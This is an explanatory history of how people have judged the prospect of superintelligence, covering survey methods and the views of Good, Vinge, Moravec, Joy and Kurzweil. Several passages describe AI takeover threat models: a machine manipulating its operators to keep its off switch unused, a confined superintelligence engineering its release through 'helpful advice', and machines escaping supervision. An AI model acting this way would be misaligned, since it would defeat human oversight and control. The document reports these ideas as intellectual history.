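# Public perception of the singularity: how people have judged the prospect of superintelligence, 1965 to 2026

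## What the singularity is and what a survey about it measures

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves, after which events become hard to foresee. The statistician I. J. Good published the core idea in 1965, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later named it. People who take it seriously have never agreed on whether to welcome it, because runaway progress might cure every disease or end the human race. Surveys are the main evidence of what everyone else thinks, but survey writers have had quite different ideas of the singularity in mind.

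### One word, several ideas

Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity will also beat them at designing machines. It can build something better than itself, which can build something better again. Good called this chain an intelligence explosion.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers splits the argument into steps that a doubter can dispute separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He claims that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He allows centuries for "before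 long" and decades for each "soon after".

Pollsters use looser terms. In polls, superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, though some pollsters write "superhuman AI" instead. Several surveys ask about a lower threshold, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that match or beat humans at nearly all tasks. The exact definition varies between surveys, so an HLMI forecast is hard to interpret without it. Someone who expects HLMI by 2050 doesn't necessarily expect an intelligence explosion, since they may think progress will level off at that point.

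The mathematical connotation of "singularity" makes most sense with a further idea, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. If computers double in speed for every two years their designers work, and the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite value. Chalmers grants that infinite speed is physically impossible, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit. He uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion.

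Others use it differently. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the talk he was hearing into three schools:

- *Intelligence explosion*, Good's idea of runaway self-improvement.
- *Accelerating change*, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil: technology feeds on itself, so progress keeps speeding up, in the strong version along curves smooth enough to put dates on.
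- *Event horizon*, Vinge's idea of a limit to prediction. To know what a smarter mind would do, you would have to be that smart yourself.

The three schools support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what the event-horizon school holds to be unpredictable. They are also assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", and he thought computer networks, brain–computer links and biology might each lead to it, as well as AI.

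Research on the intelligence explosion has since become more specific about what AI would have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well, which would face the longest delays because new factories have to be built. Ordinary survey respondents don't have these distinctions in mind. Yudkowsky complained that people who had read "a blog post about a newspaper article" used the term in another, useless sense, to mean that some crazy nerds expect something huge and unspecified. That may well be the meaning most of the public has encountered, if they have encountered any.

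### Belief, evaluation, worry, policy and salience

A hypothetical survey respondent, a nurse named Ruth, thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within her lifetime. If it does, she thinks there is a 90% chance that it will cure most of the illnesses she sees on her ward and a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. A pollster could ask her about any of these beliefs.

| What the question measures | The question | Ruth's answer |
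|---|---|---|
| Belief | Will AI come to far exceed the best humans? | Probably |
| Belief about timing | When? | In twenty years or so |
| Evaluation | Would that be good or bad? | Most likely good, possibly the worst thing ever |
| Worry | Does it worry you? | Yes, a lot |
| Policy preference | Should companies build it? | Yes, but far more slowly |
| Salience | Which two issues matter most to you? | Rent and hospital staffing |

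Ruth's views don't contradict each other, because she hopes for one outcome and fears another, and has given each a probability. A one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is enough to worry about. Slowing down would mean losing some cures, but she thinks it might lower the risk. She has rent and staffing to deal with this month, and she sees nothing she personally could do about AI. Yet one pollster would count her as an optimist, another would count her as frightened, and a third would conclude that she hardly cares. Even on extinction, she would say no if asked whether it is *likely* and yes if asked whether it *concerns* her.

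The same combinations appear in real polls. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% placed AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they make up more than nine in ten of those who expect extinction. They may be in Ruth's position, with a real belief that loses out to nearer troubles, or many of them may have ticked "likely" without much conviction. We can't tell which from a ranking question.

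In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% supported the standards without reporting the concern. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances, concerned about jobs, and in favour of slowing AI development without stopping it.

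Some questions combine several of these attitudes into a single answer. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% felt both equally. Ruth might well choose "equally both", and the result would not distinguish her from someone with faint feelings in both directions. Reports that omit the middle answer are even more misleading. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the field by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), gives a British example in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits and 43% rated the two equal. The 28% alone might suggest little worry, but it is twice the share who saw more benefits.

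Dreksler and colleagues also separate what people think from what they feel and how they act. Across 189 surveys of the public, 88% of the questions concerned knowledge or judgements, 4% emotions and 7% behaviour. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure feelings about the singularity itself. It distinguishes fear of the singularity from general feelings about it, and both from the good and bad consequences people expect. Among its 159 American participants, the correlation between fear and expecting good consequences was −0.28, where 0 would mean no connection and −1 would mean that the more fearful person always expects less good. Fearful people were therefore somewhat less hopeful, though many still expected good consequences.

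### Who answers

A survey percentage describes the public only if the people who answered resemble the public. The safest way to find such people is a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random so that every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being selected.

Most surveys about AI now run online, often through a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. Pew Research Center recruits its panel at random, and for years gave tablets and data plans to members without internet at home, so its results still come from a probability sample. Many commercial panels take whoever signs up. The company then fills quotas for age, sex or region, or weights the answers (counts some people's more heavily), until the sample matches the census. This corrects only the differences the company knows about. A panel can have the right number of women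 over sixty but too many who enjoy computers, which could bias a survey about AI.

A self-selected sample consists of people who chose to answer, and without correction it represents only them. For example, *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reported that most readers in an Epoch Times poll thought the risks of AI outweighed the rewards, but this finding describes only the readers who responded. A large sample does not make a poll representative. Fallacy Files' *How to Read a Poll* describes how the magazine Literary Digest surveyed over two million Americans in 1936, drawing mainly on its subscribers, telephone books and car registrations, and wrongly forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt.

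Few studies in this field use sound sampling. Of 112 studies whose methods Dreksler and colleagues could compare, 18% used probability samples, 39% adjusted an online sample in some way, and 43% used an online sample without adjustment. Coelho and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and admitted only those with at least 30 earlier studies and a 100% approval rate. More than half of the participants leaned left, and 45% were not at all religious. Such a sample can suggest how fear and hope are related within a person, but it can't show how many Americans are afraid.

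### How far chance alone can move a figure

Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by a little. The margin of error states how much. For a share *p*, written as a fraction, in a random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters normally quote the margin for *p* = 0.5. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if a pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true value.

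If half of the 1,277 people in a poll say that superintelligence would be bad, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way. This is 1.96 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share who gave that answer (0.5) and *n* is the number of people polled. For an answer that only 10% chose, the margin is 1.6 points. Margins are larger for subgroups because they contain fewer people. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives 3 points for a sample of 1,067 and 8 points for a group of 160 within it, so small differences between religious groups in one poll, for example, may not be real.

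Now suppose a second poll of 1,277 people, a year later, puts the share at 53%. Both figures carry chance error, and the errors combine. The political scientist Charles Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the margin for the change as

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

With equal samples and similar shares, the quantity under the square root doubles, so the margin of error for the change between two polls is about 1.41 times the margin for one. Here it is 3.9 points, so a rise of 3 points could be due to chance. The margin does not double because the polls' errors are independent and sometimes point the same way, in which case they cancel. The same caution applies to Pew Research Center's series, in which the "more concerned" share went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The 2026 margin was 1.8 points. If the earlier poll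 was equally precise, the change would have to exceed about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. A steady change over many polls is better evidence of a shift in opinion than a change between any two.

These formulas give a lower limit, because weighting widens the margin. Weighting increases the variance by a factor called the design effect, and the margin is multiplied by the square root of that factor. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults with a design effect of 1.67 and reported a margin of 3.48 points, where the simple formula gives 2.7. With the same design effect, the year-to-year margin in the invented example would rise from 3.9 points to 5. Not every pollster makes this correction. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports 2.2 points for a weighted sample of 2,000, the same as the simple formula gives, so the true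 margin is probably wider. According to ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008), no margin of this kind can be calculated for samples of volunteers. The margin also doesn't account for errors caused by badly worded questions or by people refusing to answer.

### Answers to neighbouring questions

The largest difficulty is that few representative polls ask about the singularity by name. Coelho and colleagues describe psychological studies of it as "virtually nonexistent". Dreksler and colleagues used a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023, most of which ask about AI in general. Evidence on how people judge the singularity therefore comes mostly from questions about related topics, some more closely related than others. A person who has never thought about superintelligence could answer Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life out of annoyance at chatbots. Bryson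 Gillette came closer by asking about advanced AI, with benefits and risks, timing, and regulation in separate parts of the survey.

Questions about extinction seem closest to measuring views on superintelligence, but they can also capture fear of people misusing AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of his university's poll that Americans have significant concerns about future AI threatening humans but are "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". Someone who tells a pollster that AI could wipe out humanity may be picturing a government or a terrorist with a new weapon, a danger that does not require a machine more intelligent than its owner.

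## 1965 to 1999: the first statements and their first readers

In 1959, before he wrote the paper that people now quote, I. J. Good described a machine that could design a better machine, and predicted an "explosion" after which nobody would need to work. He thought it would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the passage in a timeline that begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for the immediate destruction of every machine. There were no polls on the idea in these decades, so the limited evidence of how people received it comes from reviewers, interviewers and the users of a few internet forums.

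### Good's argument and its condition

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". "Ultraintelligent" was his word for what pollsters now call superintelligent. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind, problems that only better thinking could solve. Good had already sketched how such a machine might come about (Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, is the earlier version), and the two papers together give this argument:

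1. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good considered this the main problem.
2. At many times the expense, they build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby. A small percentage more buys a baby Newton, or better.
3. They educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.
4. The intelligence explosion begins, with each machine designing a better one.
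5. People need never invent anything again, provided that the first machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden objected to the second step. He saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that whoever could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. The fourth step requires that machine intelligence have no ceiling. In 1962 Good allowed that it might have one, though he thought it probably didn't. If it did, he pinned his hopes on specially bred human geniuses. He first guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, then in 1965 relaxed this to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

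The condition in the fifth step is strange because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, which it would do honestly only if it were already under control, or at least well disposed. As Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, people who quote the sentence often drop this condition. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for instance, ends the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make", which makes the promise unconditional.

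Good later considered what a machine that wasn't docile might do. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He didn't trust the off switch, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. He also considered a world in which machines that weren't conscious had replaced humanity. He called this pointless but gave it a utility of zero, which he ranked above the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery.

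By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, written in the third person, he recalled the opening line of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. In 1962 he had been cheerful about such competition, writing that if America and Russia each built a machine, the two machines would hold a summit by satellite and decide to merge, ideally under the control of the United Nations. Barrat, who got the note from Good's assistant after Good died, found no sign that anyone had read it out at the award ceremony.

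Good's first audiences were specialists. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, his 1965 paper grew out of talks at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers the following January. He also wrote for a wider readership in a 1965 New Scientist article, described in Toon's *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (2016). Neither the paper nor the article seems to have prompted much debate. Chalmers writes that academics largely failed to appreciate the paper at the time. Good's 1970 paper was briefly famous because he had let slip details of his secret wartime work with Alan Turing. He had expected some readers to find his remarks fanciful. He predicted that the public would fear and respect the machines, "and perhaps even" love them.

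### Vinge on why nobody could stop it

Vernor Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He presented the argument in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, and Whole Earth Review, a magazine for general readers, printed a version that winter.

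Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI, computer networks and brain–computer links, but not biology) depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved so steadily that he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In conversation, he gave a looser estimate of fifty years, reported in Wired's *Singular Visionary*. If hardware improvement levelled off instead, he expected a golden age that would also be the end of progress.

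Vinge thought people could not prevent the singularity, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". In his view, each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This claim is mainly about politics, and Vinge asserts it more than he argues for it. But Chalmers later counted a deliberate ban among the things that could stop the process.

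His argument against confinement is more careful. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping a superhuman machine locked up and examining its output before using it. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the jailers would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who within minutes of their time would have had years to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. The jailers could ignore all advice, but then they would have had little reason to build the machine. This prisoner has only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a human-like mind sped up. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, sped up and run for a thousand years, would produce one human insight.

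Vinge thought that rules built into the machine, like the laws of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, would fail for the same reason as a ban. In his view, rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, and competition would favour the more able machine.

Vinge also looked for a gentler path in what he called intelligence amplification, which meant improving people and their tools. He had hoped this would be clearly safer but admitted he couldn't show that it was. One early reader of the paper told him that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one that evolution shaped for deadly competition.

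Vinge's view of the outcome is harder to classify than his admirers or critics tend to suggest. He thought human extinction was possible, but not necessarily the scariest possibility. Minds of about human level might survive as components of larger ones, some of them only processing signals. In the best case, humans might become their own successors and live as long as the universe allowed. But a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop, and one that did grow would eventually have little in common with the person it started as. This made even the best case look somewhat like the worst. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which rests on the idea of separate minds that communicate slowly. His view would therefore not have fit a survey question about whether superintelligence would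 be good or bad. He admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

### Moravec's welcome and his reviewers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, shared Vinge's belief that the change was coming and that nobody could stop it, and he was delighted. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he describes a future in which the human race has lost its place to its own "artificial progeny", and says this is "not oblivion".

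In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) based his dates on the retina, which he said sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second. He reasoned that a computer needs at least 100 instructions to reproduce each result, or a billion instructions per second in total. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 and got ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Desktop computers of the time were a million times too slow. Since the price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected personal computers to close the gap in forty. His estimate depends on the compromise figure and on the assumption that the rest of the brain works like the retina, and a fast enough computer would still need the right software.

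He welcomed the result for three reasons. He argued that sooner or later a virus or an asteroid would come along that humans couldn't survive, and that only a larger and more capable culture could cope with it. He also thought people could join in, by having a robot surgeon copy the brain layer by layer into a computer. His main reason, though, was that he regarded the machines as descendants. He told the writer Charles Platt that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents' generation.

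In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for Wired, Platt pressed Moravec on the details. Moravec expected laws built into robot-run companies to keep them obedient, but agreed that the arrangement was "unstable". He foresaw machines in space escaping supervision and evolving until they wanted the Earth. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, though the takeover would be "swift and painless", and he thought the machines would be interested enough in their ancestors to re-create them in simulation. When Platt asked about people who didn't want any of this, Moravec said "they'll get used to it", and that they would be choosing it anyway, one household robot at a time. Elon University lists "the best thing we could hope for" as Moravec's prediction, but the phrase is Platt's summary of his view, though a fair one.

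Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) reached many more readers than Good or Vinge had. It appeared in German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and Italian, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Book Reviews of Mind Children* lists reviews in the Washington Post, the New York Times and The New Yorker within three months. Reviewers disagreed about what the book predicted as well as whether they liked it. Kirkus Reviews (1988) found "a lot of sci-fi fun and games" and told readers that the robots would not take over, although the book describes a human race swept away by its progeny.

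*No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a review in The New Yorker, called Moravec's book "a tonic book" and recommended it with two reservations. Leithauser objected that Moravec had introduced "pleasure" and "pain" as labels for a robot's success and trouble signals, then dropped the quotation marks and written as if the robot had feelings. He also suggested that mortality might be so much a part of human life that man would make himself extinct on the day he made himself immortal.

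The mathematician Roger Penrose was much more hostile. In *Matter Over Mind*, Penrose (1990) quoted the passage about the robot surgeon, which ends with the patient's abandoned body going into spasms and dying, and told readers of The New York Review of Books that some of them might not find it as "horrific" as he did. According to The Wilson Quarterly, he granted that Moravec's book was stimulating as science fiction. He objected because he believed that no computation could produce consciousness. Users of an internet newsgroup on nanotechnology were arguing about the review a week before its cover date. In *Review of Penrose's review of Moravec* (1990), one of them summed up the prospect that horrified Penrose, in which everyone moves into machines that are not conscious. Good had imagined the same world without consciousness twenty years earlier and felt no horror at it, so even agreement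 about the facts would not have settled whether the prospect was bad.

Other critics objected to Moravec's attitude more than to his reasoning. Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that another reviewer, Poovan Murugesan, complained of "irresponsible optimism". Vinge said that Moravec put the other technological optimists to shame, and quickly added that he meant it as praise.

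### De Garis, the Extropians and the young Yudkowsky

Good expected superintelligence to inspire fear and perhaps love, Vinge thought that fear would change nothing, and Moravec thought that people would come to accept it. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent much of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain, saw public opinion itself as the danger. He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects", short for artificial intellects. "Cosmists" would see building them as the species' destiny, and "Terrans" would refuse to accept even a small risk of extermination. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines existed, because afterwards would be too late. He expected billions of deaths, because the war would be fought with late-twenty-first-century weapons and over the survival of the species. He leaned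 towards the Cosmists himself and continued his work. He made the forecast in essays and interviews during the 1990s and at book length in *The Artilect War* (2005).

De Garis's forecast requires large numbers of people to care enough about superintelligence to kill over it. He had no data on whether they would, and extrapolated from how much he thought was at stake.

The Extropians came closest to an organised group of people who wanted the singularity to happen. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. Its name was meant as the opposite of entropy, or decay. They hoped for much longer lives and enhanced minds, and listed "dynamic optimism" among their principles. Their mailing list opened in 1991, and its members agreed to keep the early discussions private. According to lukeprog, the list hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Yudkowsky, the philosopher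 Nick Bostrom and others later developed in public.

Moravec also had fans on the list. More (1996), in *Moravec interview in Rage*, alerted "Moravec enthusiastics" to his interview in a magazine. The following year somebody forwarded the list a review of Moravec's next manuscript by the columnist Tom Easton. Easton (1997), in *Moravec's Mind Age*, explains that he had shelved the review because the publisher cancelled the book. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, a successor to *Mind Children*, again called intelligent machines "children of our minds". But when the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea for the Extropians' magazine in 1998, several contributors, including More, doubted that the change would be so abrupt.

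In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first posted in 1996, at seventeen, Eliezer Yudkowsky listed the world's miseries and declared that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was the meaning of life until further notice. He adopted the word "singularitarian" for people who, like him, meant to help bring it about. He argued that there was no need to worry about the outcome, because if nothing really matters there is nothing to lose, and if something does, a superintelligence will be better than people at finding out what it is and will then act on it. I. J. Good had made a milder suggestion in 1982, that one might build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve ethics afterwards.

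The weak point is the last step, from knowing what is good to doing it. A machine could understand human morality perfectly and have no motive to follow it, just as a person can understand the rules of a religion without believing in it. Yudkowsky came to accept this in the early 2000s, soon after co-founding the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) to bring about superintelligence sooner. In essays from 2008 he treated his earlier reasoning as a serious mistake. The institute also came to describe its task differently, as working out how to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion "good rather than bad". The danger it saw was that a machine indifferent to people might use the scarce resources they need to survive for something else. Yudkowsky grew more pessimistic, and in a 2025 book he predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone. He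 kept the belief that had excited him at seventeen, that machines would far surpass people and could do so quickly.

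## 2000 to 2013: Joy, Kurzweil and the comparison with religion

The idea of superintelligence reached general readers in the 2000s mainly through two American technologists, Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil. They agreed on much of what they predicted, but Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop some of it, while Kurzweil hoped to live long enough to enjoy it. Critics objected that superintelligence would not happen, that it would be bad, or that believing in it was a substitute for religious faith.

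### Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in the April 2000 issue of Wired, a magazine that had championed the digital age for most of a decade. Markoff (2000) pointed out in The New York Times that warnings like Joy's had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. But Joy had written an early version of the Unix operating system and helped develop the Java programming language.

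Joy's argument starts with computing power. In a talk from October 1999 (Joy 2000, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*), he expected the computers of 2029 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 1999. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. He thought that with such machines, and better knowledge of genes and how to build things atom by atom, a small group or even one person could design and make a new disease. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics because each might produce something that copies itself. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus keeps spreading even if the person who released it has second thoughts.

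In the Salon interview *Killjoy* (2000), Joy gave seven reasons why these technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. He said that progress was very fast, one person could do enormous damage, and nobody could take back what they had released. The work was commercial instead of military, and anyone with a good enough computer could take part, unlike in uranium refining. He added that the products blurred the line between machines and living things, and that nobody could predict the results in any detail.

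Joy could imagine monitoring companies but not every person in the world, so he concluded that either people's actions, the information or the tools had to be restricted. In Wired he called for "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Markoff reports that Joy's precedent was the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons. The precedent is imperfect because a government gave up those weapons, and Joy's main point was that governments would no longer be the only ones with the means of mass destruction.

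Superintelligence was only one part of Joy's case. He warned that superintelligent robots might compete with people for resources, but in the Salon interview he talked mostly about "crazy people" with powerful tools. Newspaper readers could easily have missed that emphasis. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) opened with supersmart machines forcing mankind into extinction.

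The evidence of how people reacted is anecdotal. That spring about 1,000 people packed a Stanford auditorium for a forum called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", where Hans Moravec argued that people should be proud to usher in their successors. Salon reported that the crowd liked Joy's call for limits but his fellow scientists were unconvinced. Joy also sent the essay to a few hundred senior colleagues at Sun. About 25 replied, all of them supportive, and he admitted that others might have disliked it and kept quiet. An old friend at Intel told him that what Joy described was much further off. The friend later wrote again to say that his daughter was thinking of studying nanotechnology and that he was now discussing the essay with her.

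### What Kurzweil promised

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that these technologies were inevitable and should be met with ethical guidelines and oversight. Kurzweil (2005) made his full case in *The Singularity Is Near*, with graphs, forecasts and answers to critics. The book did more than any other to popularize the singularity.

Kurzweil estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 quadrillion calculations per second, which he expected to cost $1,000 by 2020. The software would come from studying the brain with ever better scanners. Once machines reached the human level, they would redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles, until people without enhancements could no longer follow. He called that moment the singularity and put it in 2045. Vinge had thought nobody could see past such a point, but Kurzweil replied that physicists draw conclusions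 about black holes without having been inside one.

Kurzweil based these dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns, under which the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, and half of that falls in the 2090s. If the doubling stopped in 2050 and progress then held steady, the total would be about 2,200 years, a ninth as much. A reader could therefore accept all his graphs of the past and still doubt most of the total.

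The promises were more concrete than anything in Good or Vinge:

| What Kurzweil expected | By what means | When |
|---|---|---|
| Victory over most major diseases, and much slower ageing | Biotechnology | 2010s |
| Reversal of ageing from inside the body | Robots the size of blood cells | 2020s |
| Almost any product, made cheaply at home | Table-top molecular manufacturing | 2020s |
| Machines with human-level intelligence | Models of the brain, and faster hardware | End of the 2020s |
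| Human minds that are mostly non-biological | Tiny robots in the brain | 2030s |

The first of these dates has passed, and heart disease and cancer are still the world's leading causes of death. In 2005, many readers thought the date for human-level AI was absurd, but it seems much less so now.

It is easy to see why people liked the book, since most people want to be healthy and well off. Kurzweil also had an answer to the fear that machines would replace people. He expected people to merge with machines gradually, starting with implants, and so become the superintelligence themselves. Anyone who accepts this has less reason to ask whether it will treat us kindly. His answers to practical objections also helped. When asked about overpopulation once people stop dying, he said the same technologies would supply the material needs of any number of people. To illustrate how the body might be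 improved, he described a design for artificial red blood cells that would let a person sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours.

Kurzweil acknowledged the dangers. He thought a bioterrorist could already do more harm than an atomic bomb, and he had proposed to Congress a crash programme to defend against new viruses. But he thought relinquishment would make things worse, because it would deprive people of the benefits and drive the research underground, leaving responsible scientists without easy access to the tools needed for defence.

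### Reviews and magazine covers

Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* quotes The New York Times ("startling in scope and bravado"), The Boston Globe, The Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times, which wrote of Kurzweil's "breathtakingly better world". Publishers choose the most favorable lines, so the page shows only that the book had admirers at major newspapers. In April 2006 the Los Angeles Times reprinted a much less favorable review from the Financial Times, under the headline *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. The reviewer thought Kurzweil's metaphor suited science-fiction fans, Hollywood scriptwriters and military planners, but found it "singularly unhelpful" for ordinary people.

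Engineers got a fuller debate in June 2008, when IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. The opening essay was titled "Waiting for the Rapture", which suggests the editors were sceptical, but they published both sides. Vinge described signs that might show the singularity was approaching. Robin Hanson argued that an economy run by intelligent machines might double in size every few weeks. The science writer John Horgan argued that neuroscientists understood far too little about the brain for anyone to copy it soon.

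Time put the singularity on its cover in February 2011 with the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman's article profiled Kurzweil and presented the singularity as a serious hypothesis about the future, while admitting how strange it sounded. The cover emphasized immortality, although Kurzweil's date of 2045 referred to machine intelligence. In a warm review for Philosophy Now the same year, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Williams (2011) complimented Kurzweil's book by imagining our great-grandchildren regarding it as people now regard the Torah.

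None of this measures what the public thought. Editors choose covers they expect to sell, and people may buy a magazine about living forever without believing what it says.

### Whether it would happen and whether it would be good

Many technologists thought Joy and Kurzweil were both wrong about the facts. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos as saying that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, let alone reproduce themselves. He also doubted that people could judge technologies that did not exist, as Joy wanted, when they still couldn't agree whether cars had been good for society. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, usually arguing that the next one was really different.

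*A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), by a scientist at Xerox and a social researcher at Berkeley, was the most developed reply. Brown and Duguid recalled that futurists in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home because they considered only the technology. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Three Mile Island then greatly slowed the industry's growth. Brown and Duguid thought that society would restrain the new technologies too, and that warnings like Joy's were part of how it would do so. This contradicts Vinge's view that nobody could stop the process. But nuclear power is a favourable example for them. Countries built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in the same decades, despite treaties and protests, because rivals had more to lose by giving up weapons than by giving up power stations.

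Brown and Duguid also wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning or common sense of a five-year-old. Advances in AI have since made their claim about language out of date, so their case now has to rest on society's ability to slow a technology rather than on the limits of machines.

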